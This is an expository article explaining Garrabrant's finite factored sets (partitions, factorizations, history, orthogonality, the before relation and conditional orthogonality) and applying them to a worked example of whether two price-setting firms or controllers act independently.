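# Orthogonality in finite factored sets as a test of whether two optimizers are independent

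## The question, and the idea of a world built from factors

A finite factored set is a finite set of possible worlds together with several independent factors whose values identify each world, just as a file and a rank identify a square on a chessboard. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant introduced the structure in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) to reason about which variables come before others and which are unrelated, without drawing a causal graph. He calls variables orthogonal if they depend on no common factor.

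That definition suggests a way to test whether two processes that each steer some part of the world do so independently. Suppose two firms in one town both keep their prices high. A regulator may want to know whether each firm responds to its own costs, both follow the same trade newsletter, or one watches the other. No published work appears to set out a full formal test of this kind. Garrabrant supplies the definitions, but the step from orthogonal variables to independent optimizers is an inference from them and needs its own argument.

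### Optimizing processes, policies and three senses of independence

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and that keeps this tendency when disturbed along the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate to reduce its error. Overwriting the estimate while the program runs may delay the answer but does not change it. Similarly, if an intruder takes down some walls of a house under construction, the crew puts them up again. Billiard balls in motion have no such tendency, since moving one of them a few inches is likely to change where they all end up.

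Flint looks at the whole system, crew and bricks together, and does not assume that some part of it does the optimizing. A robot moving a vase can be divided into an engine (the robot) and an object (the vase), but it makes no sense to ask which part of a growing tree optimizes the rest. The question about two optimizers needs this division, because without it two firms and their customers are just one system that tends towards high prices. An *optimizing process* here is therefore narrower than Flint's system. It is a part of the world that tends to steer some outcome towards a target across a range of conditions. There is no accepted formal definition, and *Defining optimization*, a wiki page of the research group Dovetail, lists finding one among the group's core research problems. An optimizing process does not need a mind. Dovetail treats an agent as a special type of optimization process,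 and a ball rolling into a valley meets Flint's definition.

A *policy* is the rule by which a process chooses its action, given what it observes. For a firm, the action might be today's price and the policy "cost plus ten per cent". Two firms that bought the same pricing software run the same policy even on days when their costs, and so their prices, differ. Actions can be independent when policies are not, and the reverse, so anyone applying a test has to decide which kind of independence to test for.

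"Independent" has at least three meanings in this setting. Two variables are *statistically* independent when, under a particular probability distribution, learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. They are *causally* independent when neither influences the other and no common cause influences both. They are *structurally* independent when they depend on separate sources of randomness, so they stay statistically independent whatever probabilities those sources have.

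Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, use two coins to show how the statistical and structural senses differ. Toss two fair coins and note whether they match. The first coin is statistically independent of the match, which has probability one half whether that coin shows heads or tails. But this depends on the exact odds. If the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, a match has probability 0.51 when the first coin shows heads and 0.49 when it shows tails. The two coins, by contrast, remain independent of each other however anyone loads them. (The paper puts the bias on the first coin, which is a slip: as long as the second coin is fair, the match has probability one half whatever the first coin shows.)

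### From causal graphs to factors

The best-known formal treatment of the causal sense is Judea Pearl's, which uses a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. Statistical data can often reveal which way the arrows run. Garrabrant admired the method but objected that someone must first choose the variables, and may choose badly, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom. Including every variable definable on the set of worlds does not help, because many are deterministic functions of one another, and Pearl's basic method of inference lacks tools for that case. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he connected this problem to decision theory, because when an agent simulates another agent or predicts the result of its own choice, some variables are coarse copies of others, which causal graphs handle badly. He presented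 factored sets as a replacement in a talk and a paper that year. In 2024 he and five co-authors restated the framework as *factored space models*, in which the factors correspond to "background variables" and orthogonality is called structural independence. One of the five, Matthias Mayer, extended the theory from finite sets to general probability spaces in *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024, revised 2025).

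### Partitions and factorizations

Garrabrant starts with only a finite set S of possible worlds. A *partition* of S divides it into non-empty parts so that each world is in exactly one part. A partition can be treated as a variable, with each part as a value, or as a question about the world, with each part as an answer. On the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, for example, the question "even or odd?" is the partition with parts {0, 2} and {1, 3}, or 02|13 for short.

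A partition X is *finer* than a partition Y, and Y is *coarser* than X, when any two worlds in the same part of X are also in the same part of Y. Anyone who knows the value of X then also knows the value of Y. The discrete partition, which gives every world its own part, is the finest, and the trivial partition, which has a single part and carries no information, is the coarsest. The *common refinement* of several partitions puts two worlds in the same part exactly when all of them do, so knowing its value is equivalent to knowing the value of each partition. For example, the common refinement of 02|13 (even or odd) and 01|23 (low or high) is the discrete partition, because the two answers together identify the number.

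A *factorization* of S is a set of nontrivial partitions, called *factors*, such that for every way of choosing one part from each factor, exactly one world lies in all the chosen parts. A *factored set* is S together with one of its factorizations. A partition presents S as a sum of separate pieces, while a factorization presents it as a product. The factors describe each world completely, because no choice of parts leaves more than one world, and their values combine freely, because every choice leaves at least one. The partitions 01|23 and 0|123 fail both requirements, because the parts 23 and 0 have no number in common, while 23 and 123 have two.

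Because every combination of parts picks out one world, the number of worlds equals the product of the numbers of parts. For the same reason all the parts of a given factor have the same size. These two facts are enough to find every factorization of {0, 1, 2, 3}. The only ways to write 4 as a product of whole numbers above 1 are 4 itself and 2 × 2, so there is either a single factor with four parts or a pair of factors that each cut the set in half. There are three ways to cut four things in half, and any two of them work:

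- 0|1|2|3 alone
- 01|23 and 02|13
- 01|23 and 03|12
- 02|13 and 03|12

A set whose size is a prime number p has only one factorization. The numbers of parts in its factors must multiply to p, and each factor has at least two parts, so there can be only one factor, with p parts. That factor is the discrete partition, and Garrabrant calls this factorization trivial. For other sizes the count grows fast, from 61 factorizations of a six-element set to 15,121 of a ten-element set. Garrabrant was surprised to find no entry for these numbers in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and he added one in April 2021.

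The set alone does not determine which factorization to use. In binary, the four numbers are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The partition 01|23 then gives the value of the first bit, 02|13 gives the value of the second, and 03|12 gives whether the two bits are equal. Any two of these determine the third, and nothing in the set of four worlds makes one pair more basic than another. In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant described a factorization as a "preferred basis", a decision about which variables are primitive and which are derived from them. Any verdict about independence depends heavily on that decision, since a different choice of factors can turn a primitive variable into a derived one.

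Probability enters through *product distributions*, the distributions under which all the factors are statistically independent. If [s]_b stands for the part of factor b that contains the world s, the condition is

P(s) = P([s]_b1) × P([s]_b2) × … × P([s]_bn),

with one term for each factor. In a world of three bits that equal 1 with probabilities p, q and r, the world 101 has probability p(1 − q)r. An arbitrary distribution over the eight worlds takes seven numbers to specify, and a product distribution takes three. Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every product distribution.

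When there is statistical data, he thinks of the factors as independent sources of randomness, and their independence is a substantive claim about the world. Suppose a regulator models the costs of two firms as two factors, but both costs rise and fall with the price of oil. No product distribution over those two factors will fit the data, so the model needs another factor for the oil price.

### Two controllers in eight worlds

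A small example can include a common source of that kind. One controller chooses a bit A, and another chooses a bit B. The world has three factors, the bits U1, U2 and C, and therefore eight possible states. U1 and U2 stand for circumstances particular to each controller, like the separate costs of two firms. C stands for a signal that both can read, like the trade newsletter. The operation "xor" gives 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

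In the *separate wiring*, A = U1 and B = U2. Each controller follows its own source, and C plays no part.

In the *shared wiring*, A = U1 xor C and B = U2 xor C. Each controller copies its own source when C is 0 and inverts it when C is 1.

In the *copying wiring*, A = U1 and B = A xor U2. The controller that chooses B observes A, then repeats it if U2 is 0 and reverses it if U2 is 1. This wiring doesn't use C either.

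| U1 | U2 | C | Separate: A, B | Shared: A, B | Copying: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

A set of eight worlds has 1,681 factorizations, of which 840 consist of three two-valued factors. There are 40,320 ways to label the worlds with three-bit strings. Each of the 840 factorizations corresponds to 48 of these labellings, because the bits can be ordered in six ways and their 0s and 1s swapped in eight. The example chooses one of the 840 by stipulating that U1, U2 and C are the independent sources. Someone studying real controllers would have to justify that choice.

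The example also leaves out targets. A and B are only actions, and the wirings specify how each controller arrives at its action but not what it is trying to achieve. They therefore bear on whether the two choices are independent but don't settle whether the controllers optimize anything.

Under all three wirings, each of the four combinations of A and B occurs in exactly two of the eight worlds. If U1, U2 and C are fair coins, each combination has probability one quarter, so a regulator who sees only A and B cannot tell the wirings apart, no matter how long they observe.

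## History, orthogonality and the before relation

In the example with two controllers, the factors that A and B depend on differ from one wiring to the next. Garrabrant makes "depends on" exact with an operation that combines two worlds. For worlds s and t and a set G of factors, the *chimera function* χ_G(s, t) returns the one world that agrees with s on every factor in G and with t on every other factor. This world always exists because every combination of factor values gives a world. In the example, a world can be written as its values of U1, U2 and C, in that order. If s is 011 and t is 110, taking U1 from s and the other two values from t gives 010.

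The set G *generates* a variable X if χ_G(s, t) has the same value of X as s for all worlds s and t. In other words, changing the factors outside G never changes X. Equivalently, the values of the factors in G determine the value of X. To prove this, first suppose that G generates X and that s and t agree on all of G. Then χ_G(s, t) is t, so t has the same value of X as s. Conversely, suppose that any two worlds that agree on G also agree on X. Since χ_G(s, t) agrees with s on G, it has the same value of X as s.

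### History, the smallest generating set

The *history* of X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that generates X. "Smallest" means that every other generating set contains it, which is a stronger requirement than having the fewest members. X would have no history if two different generating sets tied for the fewest members, since neither would contain the other. A listener asked why this couldn't happen when Garrabrant presented the definition in a May 2021 talk, transcribed as *Finite Factored Sets*.

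If two sets of factors generate X, the factors they have in common also generate X. Suppose G and H each generate X, and take any worlds s and t. Let r be χ_H(s, t), the world that agrees with s on the factors in H and with t on the rest. Because H generates X, r has the same value of X as s. Now form χ_G(r, t). Because G generates X, this world has the same value of X as r, and therefore as s. It agrees with s on the factors in both G and H, and with t on all the others, so the common factors generate X. The full set of factors generates every variable, so X has at least one generating set, and a finite factored set has only finitely many. The factors common to all of them therefore also generate X, and they form its history.

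The argument relies on G and H being sets of factors, not just any partitions. Garrabrant (2021) posted the same definitions on LessWrong in *Finite Factored Sets: Orthogonality and Time*, where Chris van Merwijk suggested a simpler one, in which any collection of partitions generates X if their values fix the value of X. Garrabrant replied that this was possible but that he didn't think it would be useful, and that it would not extend to partitions of only some of the worlds, which he needs for conditioning. Van Merwijk had guessed, without checking, that the intersection of two generating collections would also generate X. This fails on the set {0, 1, 2, 3}. The partition 01|23 is generated by itself, and also by 02|13 and 03|12 together, since they identify the number. The intersection of these two collections is empty, and an empty collection fixes only constants.

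Finiteness matters too. Garrabrant considers an infinite set of bits and asks whether only finitely many of them are 1. If any single bit, or any million bits, are left out, the rest still determine the answer. The intersection of all generating sets is therefore empty, even though the answer is not constant.

### Changing one factor at a time

Testing factors one at a time is a quicker way to find a history than listing generating sets. A factor belongs to h(X) exactly when changing that factor alone changes X in at least one world. Garrabrant uses this fact inside a longer proof without stating it as a result, but it follows from the definition. Suppose two worlds differ only in factor b and have different values of X. Every other factor has the same value in both worlds, so no set of factors without b can generate X. If no such pair of worlds exists, all the factors except b generate X,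 so the smallest generating set does not include b.

Take the shared wiring, where A = U1 xor C. Flipping U1 alone changes A, and so does flipping C alone. Flipping U2 alone never does. So h(A) is {U1, C}. The same procedure gives the other histories:

| Wiring | h(A) | h(B) | Factors in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | {U1} | {U2} | none |
| Shared | {U1, C} | {U2, C} | C |
| Copying | {U1} | {U1, U2} | U1 |

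A factor can be in a variable's history even if it affects the variable only in some worlds. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, illustrates this in his *Alignment Newsletter* summary of the framework by reading three bits as a binary number and asking whether it is at least 2. The middle bit is in the history of the answer, although it matters only when the first bit is 0, because a first bit of 1 already makes the number at least 4. The last bit is not in the history, because changing it only swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on, which never changes the answer. History therefore doesn't measure how strong a dependence is. The trade newsletter is in the history of a firm's prices whether the firm follows it every day or one day in a thousand.

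A mechanism can also use a factor that doesn't affect the result. In the shared wiring, both controllers read C, but C inverts either both actions or neither, so whether A and B match depends only on U1 and U2. The history of a pair is always the union of the two histories, so the history of (A, B) is {U1, U2, C}. But a function of the pair, such as whether A and B match, can have a smaller history.

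### Orthogonality

Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common, and *entangled* otherwise. (The term is unrelated to the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.) A and B are orthogonal in the separate wiring. They are entangled through C in the shared wiring and through U1 in the copying wiring. A regulator cannot distinguish the wirings using data from fair coins, so it would need to learn the wiring some other way before it could use the definition.

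Orthogonality can also be described without histories. X and Y are orthogonal exactly when the factors can be divided into two groups, so that one group fixes X and the other fixes Y.

- If X is orthogonal to Y, then Y is orthogonal to X.
- If X is orthogonal to Z, then so is every function of X. For example, if one firm's price is orthogonal to another's, then so is the answer to "is the price above ten euros?"
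- If X and Y are each orthogonal to Z, then the pair (X, Y) is orthogonal to Z.

If a variable is orthogonal to each of two others, it is also orthogonal to the two together, but statistical independence lacks this property. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a message scrambled by combining each bit, using xor, with a fair random bit. The message is statistically independent of the random bits and of the scrambled text, each taken separately, but anyone who has both can recover it. The message is not orthogonal to the scrambled text, because the scrambled text depends on the message and so their histories overlap. For a regulator, this means that if a firm's price is orthogonal to each rival's price, it is also orthogonal to all of them together, whereas pairwise statistical tests can't rule out dependence on the rivals' prices taken together.

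Only a constant variable is orthogonal to itself. A history that shares no factor with itself must be empty, and a variable that no factor affects has the same value in every world. An empty history also shares no factor with any other history, so a constant is orthogonal to every variable. This can make orthogonality misleading as a test of independence. Suppose two firms agree to charge 100 euros, and an economist builds a model in which both charge 100 euros in every world. The prices are orthogonal in this model despite the agreement. The model can represent the agreement as a common factor only if it includes worlds in which the firms agreed on a different price.

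Each variable also has a most detailed variable orthogonal to it. Garrabrant pointed out in the *Finite Factored Sets* talk that this is the common refinement of all the factors outside that variable's history. For A in the separate wiring, the most detailed orthogonal variable is the pair (U2, C). In the shared wiring it is U2 alone, so the variables orthogonal to A are exactly the functions of U2.

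### Before and strictly before

Garrabrant says that X is *before* Y if every factor in h(X) is also in h(Y), and that X is *strictly before* Y if h(Y) also has at least one factor that h(X) lacks. In the copying wiring, h(A) is {U1} and h(B) is {U1, U2}, so A is strictly before B. In the separate and shared wirings, neither action is before the other, even though the shared wiring entangles A with B, as the copying wiring does.

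Orthogonality alone determines the before relation. Garrabrant proves that X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X.

One direction is immediate, because if h(X) is a subset of h(Y), then any history disjoint from h(Y) is also disjoint from h(X).

For the other direction, suppose that X is not before Y. Then some factor b is in h(X) but not in h(Y). A factor is itself a variable, and the history of b is {b}, because b fixes its own value and is not constant. So b is orthogonal to Y but entangled with X.

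In the copying wiring, the variables orthogonal to B are the functions of C, including the constants. All of them are also orthogonal to A, as the theorem requires, because A is before B. U2 is orthogonal to A but not to B, so B is not before A.

Garrabrant holds that it is natural to interpret time as a closure property of orthogonality, even apart from the rest of his framework. This would mean that anyone with a complete list of which variables are orthogonal could work out an order among them without measuring when anything happened.

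### How much does "before" have to do with time?

The history of X is exactly the set of factors that are before X, so the name "history" fits the definition of "before". Garrabrant notes that this argument is circular and only partly justifies the names. Shah adds that larger histories correspond to later times only if the factorization is the right one.

A closer comparison for history is the past light cone of an event in physics, which is the region of spacetime from which a signal could have reached the event. If one event causes another, the light cone of the cause lies inside that of the effect. In the *Finite Factored Sets* talk, Garrabrant illustrated history with the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell lives or dies at every step depending on its own state and the states of its eight neighbours. He took the starting state of each cell as a factor. After one step, a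 cell's history is a three-by-three square of starting cells, and after two steps it is a five-by-five square. A cell at step one is before a cell at step two if the smaller square lies inside the larger one. Two cells are orthogonal if their squares don't overlap. At the end of the talk, he also compared history to a version of entropy without numbers, with later variables having more entropy, but he called this speculation.

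Garrabrant and colleagues also justify the term "before" by supposing that the factors' values become known one after another. They argue that if X is before Y, X's value is always settled no later than Y's. This is correct if "settled" means certain to be known whatever values the factors take, but it can fail in a particular run. For example, let X be whether U1 and U2 differ, and let Y be whether both equal 1. Each has the history {U1, U2}, so X is before Y. But if U1 becomes known first and equals 0, Y is already settled (they are not both 1) while X still depends on U2.

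The same pair of variables, whether both bits equal 1 and whether the bits differ, shows that different variables can have equal histories. Each is then before the other, but neither is strictly before the other or determines it. If both bits equal 1, they don't differ, but knowing that they aren't both 1 leaves open whether they differ. Knowing that they are equal also leaves open whether they are both 1.

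A coarser variable is always before a finer one, because any factors that fix the finer variable also fix the coarser one. So "is the price above ten euros?" is before the exact price, although both are settled at the same moment. The average temperature of a year is before the full record of daily temperatures, even though nobody can compute that average until the year is over. In cases like these, "before" means that the first variable depends on no factors beyond those the second depends on, which has little to do with time.

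Van Merwijk raised other odd cases in the Garrabrant thread. He imagined a physical field whose laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, with the state of the field at time 0 as the factors. The field at a given place is then later at time 2 than at time 1, but also later at time −2 than at time −1, so the future runs in both directions from time 0. He thought this captured the symmetry of the laws rather well, but was less sure what to make of comparisons across time 0, such as the field at time 1 being before the field at time −2.

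His other case was a computer that calculates a deterministic function, in a model that includes only worlds where it does so correctly. Because the output is a function of the input, the output is before the input in the model, although the computer receives the input first. Van Merwijk suspected this was a desirable property. He expected the result to disappear once the model also allowed worlds where the computer does not perform the calculation. Garrabrant did not reply to these points in the thread.

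The computer case is relevant to optimizers because a policy is a function from observations to actions. If a firm always charges its cost plus ten per cent, its price and its cost divide the worlds in the same way, so they are the same partition and have the same history. The framework therefore cannot represent that the cost came first.

Garrabrant accepts this consequence. At the *Finite Factored Sets* talk, Vanessa Kosoy asked him how his method could handle determinism, since a deterministic world would yield a single outcome and no distribution to learn from. He replied that he meant only that some variables are functions of others, then described what he saw as his real disagreement with Pearl. In a causal graph, one can draw an arrow from X to Y and another from X to an exact copy of X. The original is then before Y and the copy isn't, although the two always have the same value and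 swapping them in the graph would not change the data. Garrabrant holds that "there isn't a reality to the variable beyond its information content", so the copy and the original are the same partition and must have the same relation to Y.

On this view, a regulator can learn less from the order of A and B than it may seem. Suppose the first firm copies its price from the newsletter, and the second combines the newsletter with its own costs. The first firm's price is strictly before the second's, as in the copying wiring, whether the second firm watches its rival or only reads the same newsletter. The relation establishes only that the second price depends on everything the first depends on, and on something more. To find out which firm reads what, the regulator would have to model ways in which the first firm's price could differ from the newsletter's.

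### Translating a causal graph into factors

A factored set uses histories in place of the arrows of a directed graph. A directed path from one variable to another corresponds to the before relation, and the absence of a common ancestor corresponds to orthogonality.

When a graph is translated into a factored set, its variables cannot all be factors if they are dependent, because factors must be independent. Filan raised this problem during the *Finite Factored Sets* talk with a graph R → S → T of three binary variables, whose arrows allow the variables to be dependent. Garrabrant answered that the factors should be R itself, a function that gives S for each value of R, and a function that gives T for each value of S. There are four functions from one bit to another, so this produces 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 worlds instead of the eight combinations of R, S and T. Filan suggested thinking of the factors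 as what was true "at the origin of time", and Garrabrant agreed.

The simplest case is a graph X → Y with two binary variables. Shah uses rain and a wet sidewalk. The factors are three bits:

- X, whether it rains
- Y0, whether the sidewalk gets wet if it does not rain
- Y1, whether the sidewalk gets wet if it rains

The actual value of Y is Y0 when X is 0 and Y1 when X is 1. Rain and a wet sidewalk can be strongly dependent even though the three factors are independent. Let p, q and r be the probabilities that X, Y0 and Y1 equal 1. Then

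- P(X = 0, Y = 0) = (1 − p)(1 − q)
- P(X = 0, Y = 1) = (1 − p)q
- P(X = 1, Y = 0) = p(1 − r)
- P(X = 1, Y = 1) = pr

Every distribution over X and Y has this form, with q as the chance of a wet sidewalk on a dry day and r as the chance on a rainy day. Under Garrabrant's answer to Filan, Y0 and Y1 would merge into one factor with four values. That also works, but it allows a correlation between Y0 and Y1 that no observation of X and Y could reveal, because each day is either dry or rainy and shows only one of the two.

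We can find the history of Y with the one-factor test. Changing Y0 alone changes Y when X is 0, changing Y1 alone changes Y when X is 1, and changing X alone changes Y whenever Y0 and Y1 differ. So h(Y) is {X, Y0, Y1}. Since h(X) is {X}, a proper subset of h(Y), X is strictly before Y.

Garrabrant and colleagues extend this construction to any causal graph with finitely many variables, each taking finitely many values. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. Each variable has one factor for every combination of its parents' values, and that factor gives the value the variable takes if the combination occurs. A binary variable with three binary parents therefore needs eight factors. A variable's history consists of its own factors and those of all its ancestors. They use this to prove that one variable is an ancestor of another exactly when the first is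 strictly before the second in the factored set. Two variables are orthogonal when they have no common ancestor, counting each variable as an ancestor of itself.

The copying wiring fits the graph A → B, but it is more specific than the translation of that graph, which gives B two separate factors, one for each value of A. In the copying wiring, a single bit U2 replaces both factors, and B equals U2 when A is 0 and the opposite of U2 when A is 1. A is strictly before B in both the wiring and the translation. But the variable "do A and B match?" depends only on U2 in the copying wiring, so it is orthogonal to A, while in the translation it depends on all three factors and is entangled with A. A graph with only A and B as nodes cannot represent this difference, because the match is a function of the two and not a node.

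The translation preserves ancestors but not parents. In the chain R → S → T, R is strictly before T, with or without a direct arrow from R to T. Garrabrant sees this as an advantage because parenthood depends on which variables the graph includes. Adding an intermediate variable turns a parent into a more distant ancestor but doesn't change the before relation. He hopes that this, along with the freedom to make variables finer or coarser, will eventually let the theory handle continuous time, where there is no next moment for an arrow to point to.

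### Why graphs fail when some variables are functions of others

An obvious repair for a graph that lacks some variable is to add it as another node. With functions of existing variables, this can leave no correct graph at all. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a list of numbers, their mean, and a further variable that depends on the mean. Suppose the list contains the prices in every shop in a town, and a newspaper publishes an estimate of the average price, equal to the true average plus an independent error. These variables satisfy three statements about independence:

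- Given the average, the estimate is independent of the price list. Someone who knows the average learns nothing more about the estimate from individual prices.
- Given the price list, the estimate is independent of the average, because the list already fixes the average.
- With nothing given, the estimate depends on the prices and their average.

No causal graph with these variables as its nodes can match all three statements. In Pearl's graphs, no choice of other variables to hold fixed will separate two variables joined by an arrow. The estimate's independence from the price list and from the average therefore rules out an arrow between it and any price or the average. The estimate then has no arrows, so it is independent of everything, which contradicts its dependence on the average.

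Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the *intersection axiom*, a general rule for independence in graphs. If a graph separates Z from X given Y, and Z from Y given X, then it also separates Z from X and Y together. This rule fails in ordinary probability when one variable is a function of another. The graph that most people would draw, with arrows from the prices to the average and from the average to the estimate, correctly represents the other two statements but not the independence of the average and the estimate given the price list. An older extension of the graphical method, D-separation (with a capital D), allows for nodes that are functions of their parents, but according to Garrabrant and colleagues it does not cover this case either.

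In a factored set, the average is another partition. If each shop's price is a factor and the newspaper's error is one more, then the price list and the average have the same history, which is the set of all the shops' factors. The history of the estimate contains these and the error, so both the list and the average are strictly before it. Given the full list, the average is constant, and a constant is orthogonal to everything, which explains the independence that the graph does not represent. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if a graph matches all the independences among its variables under some distribution, then so does some factored space model.

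## Orthogonality given a third variable

The newspaper's estimate is orthogonal to the average price given the price list, but "given" does not yet have an exact meaning. The case of two firms in one town also requires one. The firms buy from the same suppliers, pay the same taxes and sell to the same people, so their prices probably have some factor in common. If all processes share some past, no two of them will pass a test of plain orthogonality. A regulator wants to know whether anything connects the firms beyond the surroundings they share, and can find out by holding those surroundings fixed and asking which factors still make each price vary.

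### History within a subset of worlds

Holding a variable fixed means considering only the worlds in which it has a particular value. Let E be a subset of this kind. Garrabrant defines the history of X given E, written h(X | E), in a way that amounts to the smallest set G of factors that meets two requirements:

- *Fixing.* Among the worlds in E, the values of the factors in G determine the value of X.
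- *Product.* E splits as a product between G and the remaining factors. If one world in E supplies the values for G and another world in E supplies the values for the rest, the world that combines them is also in E.

Both requirements hold exactly when, for all worlds s and t in E, the chimera function χ_G(s, t) gives a world that is in E and has the same value of X as s. If E is the whole set of worlds, the product requirement always holds, because every combination of factor values is a world. In that case, h(X | E) equals h(X).

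The product requirement is necessary because the fixing requirement alone can give the wrong result, as Mayer shows with a two-coin example. Suppose someone tosses two coins and reports only that they landed alike. The factors are the coins, U1 and U2, and E contains the worlds 00 and 11. The set {U1} fixes the first coin and {U2} fixes the second. These sets share no factor, so the coins would count as orthogonal, although anyone who sees one coin knows the other.

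The fixing requirement alone would also leave some variables without a history. Since the coins landed alike, {U2} fixes the first coin as well as {U1} does, so there is no smallest set.

The product requirement solves both problems. Taking U1 from the world 00 and U2 from the world 11 gives 01, which is not in E because the coins differ. So neither {U1} nor {U2} qualifies. Each coin therefore has the history {U1, U2} given E, and the two coins are entangled.

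Mayer calls the product requirement the "rectangle condition". For the factors in G to stay independent of the others within E, every combination of values that G can take in E must be possible alongside every combination the others can take. When E makes the possible values of some factors depend on one another, as the report does for the two coins, a history must contain all of those factors or none.

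A history can therefore shrink or grow when we restrict the worlds to E. It shrinks if E already determines what some factor would have contributed, and it grows if E ties one of its factors to a factor outside it. Adding factors to a set that meets both requirements can also make it fail, which never happens on the whole set of worlds. Suppose there is a third coin, U3, which the report does not mention. Then {U3} meets both requirements for the third coin, but {U1, U3} does not, because it includes U1 without U2.

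### Orthogonality within each part

X and Y are *orthogonal given E* if h(X | E) and h(Y | E) have no factor in common. They are *orthogonal given Z*, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if they are orthogonal given every part of Z.

In the newspaper example, fixing the average constrains the shops' factors jointly but does not constrain the newspaper's error. The history of the price list then contains only shops' factors, and the history of the estimate contains only the error, so the list and the estimate are orthogonal given the average.

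Two variables are orthogonal given Z only if they are orthogonal given every value of Z. Suppose two firms set their prices separately in good years but agree on them in bad years. Their prices are not orthogonal given the state of the economy, however rare the bad years are.

However, an overlap between histories in different parts doesn't prevent orthogonality. Suppose a lorry delivers to one of two firms each day. The firm that receives the delivery bases its price on the delivery's cost, and the other bases its price on the cost of its old stock. The prices are orthogonal given which firm receives the delivery, even though the delivery's cost is in the history of the first firm's price on some days and the second firm's on others. Garrabrant's definitions also allow histories in different subsets to be compared, but he is unsure whether this is philosophically meaningful.

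Plain orthogonality is the special case in which Z is constant and so has only one part. If Z fixes X, then X is constant within each part of Z and so is orthogonal to everything given Z. Garrabrant proves that X is orthogonal to itself given Z exactly when Z fixes X.

### A common input and a common result

In the shared wiring, A = U1 xor C and B = U2 xor C, so the two actions are entangled through C. In the four worlds where C is 0, A equals U1 and B equals U2. U1 and U2 combine freely there, so the product requirement holds for {U1} and for {U2}. Conditioning on C = 0 therefore shrinks the history of A from {U1, C} to {U1}, and that of B from {U2, C} to {U2}. Where C is 1, each action is the opposite of its source, which gives the same two histories. The histories are disjoint for both values of C, so A and B are orthogonal given C.

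In the shared wiring, A and B are entangled given whether they match. They match exactly when U1 equals U2, so conditioning on a match leaves the worlds 000, 001, 110 and 111, with the values in the order U1, U2, C. C can still vary freely, but U1 and U2 must be equal, so a set that meets the product requirement contains both of them or neither. {C} does not determine A, and {U1, U2} does not either, because flipping C still flips A. Only the full set {U1, U2, C} qualifies for A, and the same is true for B, so the two are entangled given a match. The worlds where the actions differ give the same result.

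The effect of selection is easier to see in the separate wiring, where A = U1 and B = U2, because A and B were already not orthogonal in the shared wiring. In the separate wiring, the two actions are orthogonal until we consider only the worlds where they match. That restriction links U1 to U2, just as the report linked the two coins, and both histories become {U1, U2}. Similarly, a regulator who opens a file only when two firms charge the same price will find matching prices in every file, even if every firm sets its price independently.

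The table gives h(A) and h(B), in that order, for each wiring and each choice of what to hold fixed.

| Held fixed | Separate | Shared | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {U1} and {U2}: orthogonal | {U1, C} and {U2, C}: entangled | {U1} and {U1, U2}: entangled |
| C | {U1} and {U2}: orthogonal | {U1} and {U2}: orthogonal | {U1} and {U1, U2}: entangled |
| Whether A and B match | {U1, U2} for both: entangled | {U1, U2, C} for both: entangled | {U1} for both: entangled |
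| U1 | none and {U2}: orthogonal | {C} and {U2, C}: entangled | none and {U2}: orthogonal |

If a regulator objects to watching a rival but not to following the same newsletter, holding C fixed gives the right answers, because only the copying wiring fails the test. Holding fixed whether the actions match makes them entangled under every wiring, because each action then determines the other, so this test can't distinguish the wirings.

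Selecting cases by a joint result can leave the processes orthogonal. Suppose two firms choose independently among many possible prices, and a regulator studies only the days when both charge more than ten euros. These days form a product, since any high price of one firm can occur with any high price of the other, so the prices remain orthogonal. The remaining days, when at least one firm charges ten euros or less, do not form a product. Either firm can charge a high price on one of these days, but not both on the same day, so the prices are entangled. Selecting the days when the prices are within a euro of each other also entangles them, because the range open to one firm then depends on what the other charges.

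Pearl's causal graphs show the same two effects through a criterion called *d-separation*. A *collider* on a walk is a node that the arrows on both sides point into, like the match in A → match ← B. Two variables are d-connected given Z if some walk between them has all its colliders in Z and all its other nodes outside Z. Otherwise they are d-separated. The walk A ← C → B has no collider, so it connects A and B unless we hold C fixed. The walk through the match connects them only if we hold the match fixed. Garrabrant and colleagues translate graphs into factored sets and prove that nodes are d-separated exactly when the corresponding variables are conditionally orthogonal.

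### Five rules

Garrabrant proves that conditional orthogonality obeys five rules. Here (Y, W) is the pair of variables Y and W, that is, their common refinement.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If X ⊥ Y \| Z, then Y ⊥ X \| Z | The order of the two variables doesn't matter |
| Decomposition | If X ⊥ (Y, W) \| Z, then X ⊥ Y \| Z and X ⊥ W \| Z | A variable orthogonal to a pair is orthogonal to each member |
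| Weak union | If X ⊥ (Y, W) \| Z, then X ⊥ Y \| (Z, W) | A variable orthogonal to a pair stays orthogonal to one member when we also hold the other fixed |
| Contraction | If X ⊥ Y \| Z and X ⊥ W \| (Z, Y), then X ⊥ (Y, W) \| Z | A variable orthogonal to Y, and to W once we also hold Y fixed, is orthogonal to the pair |
| Composition | If X ⊥ Y \| Z and X ⊥ W \| Z, then X ⊥ (Y, W) \| Z | A variable orthogonal to each of two others is orthogonal to the pair |

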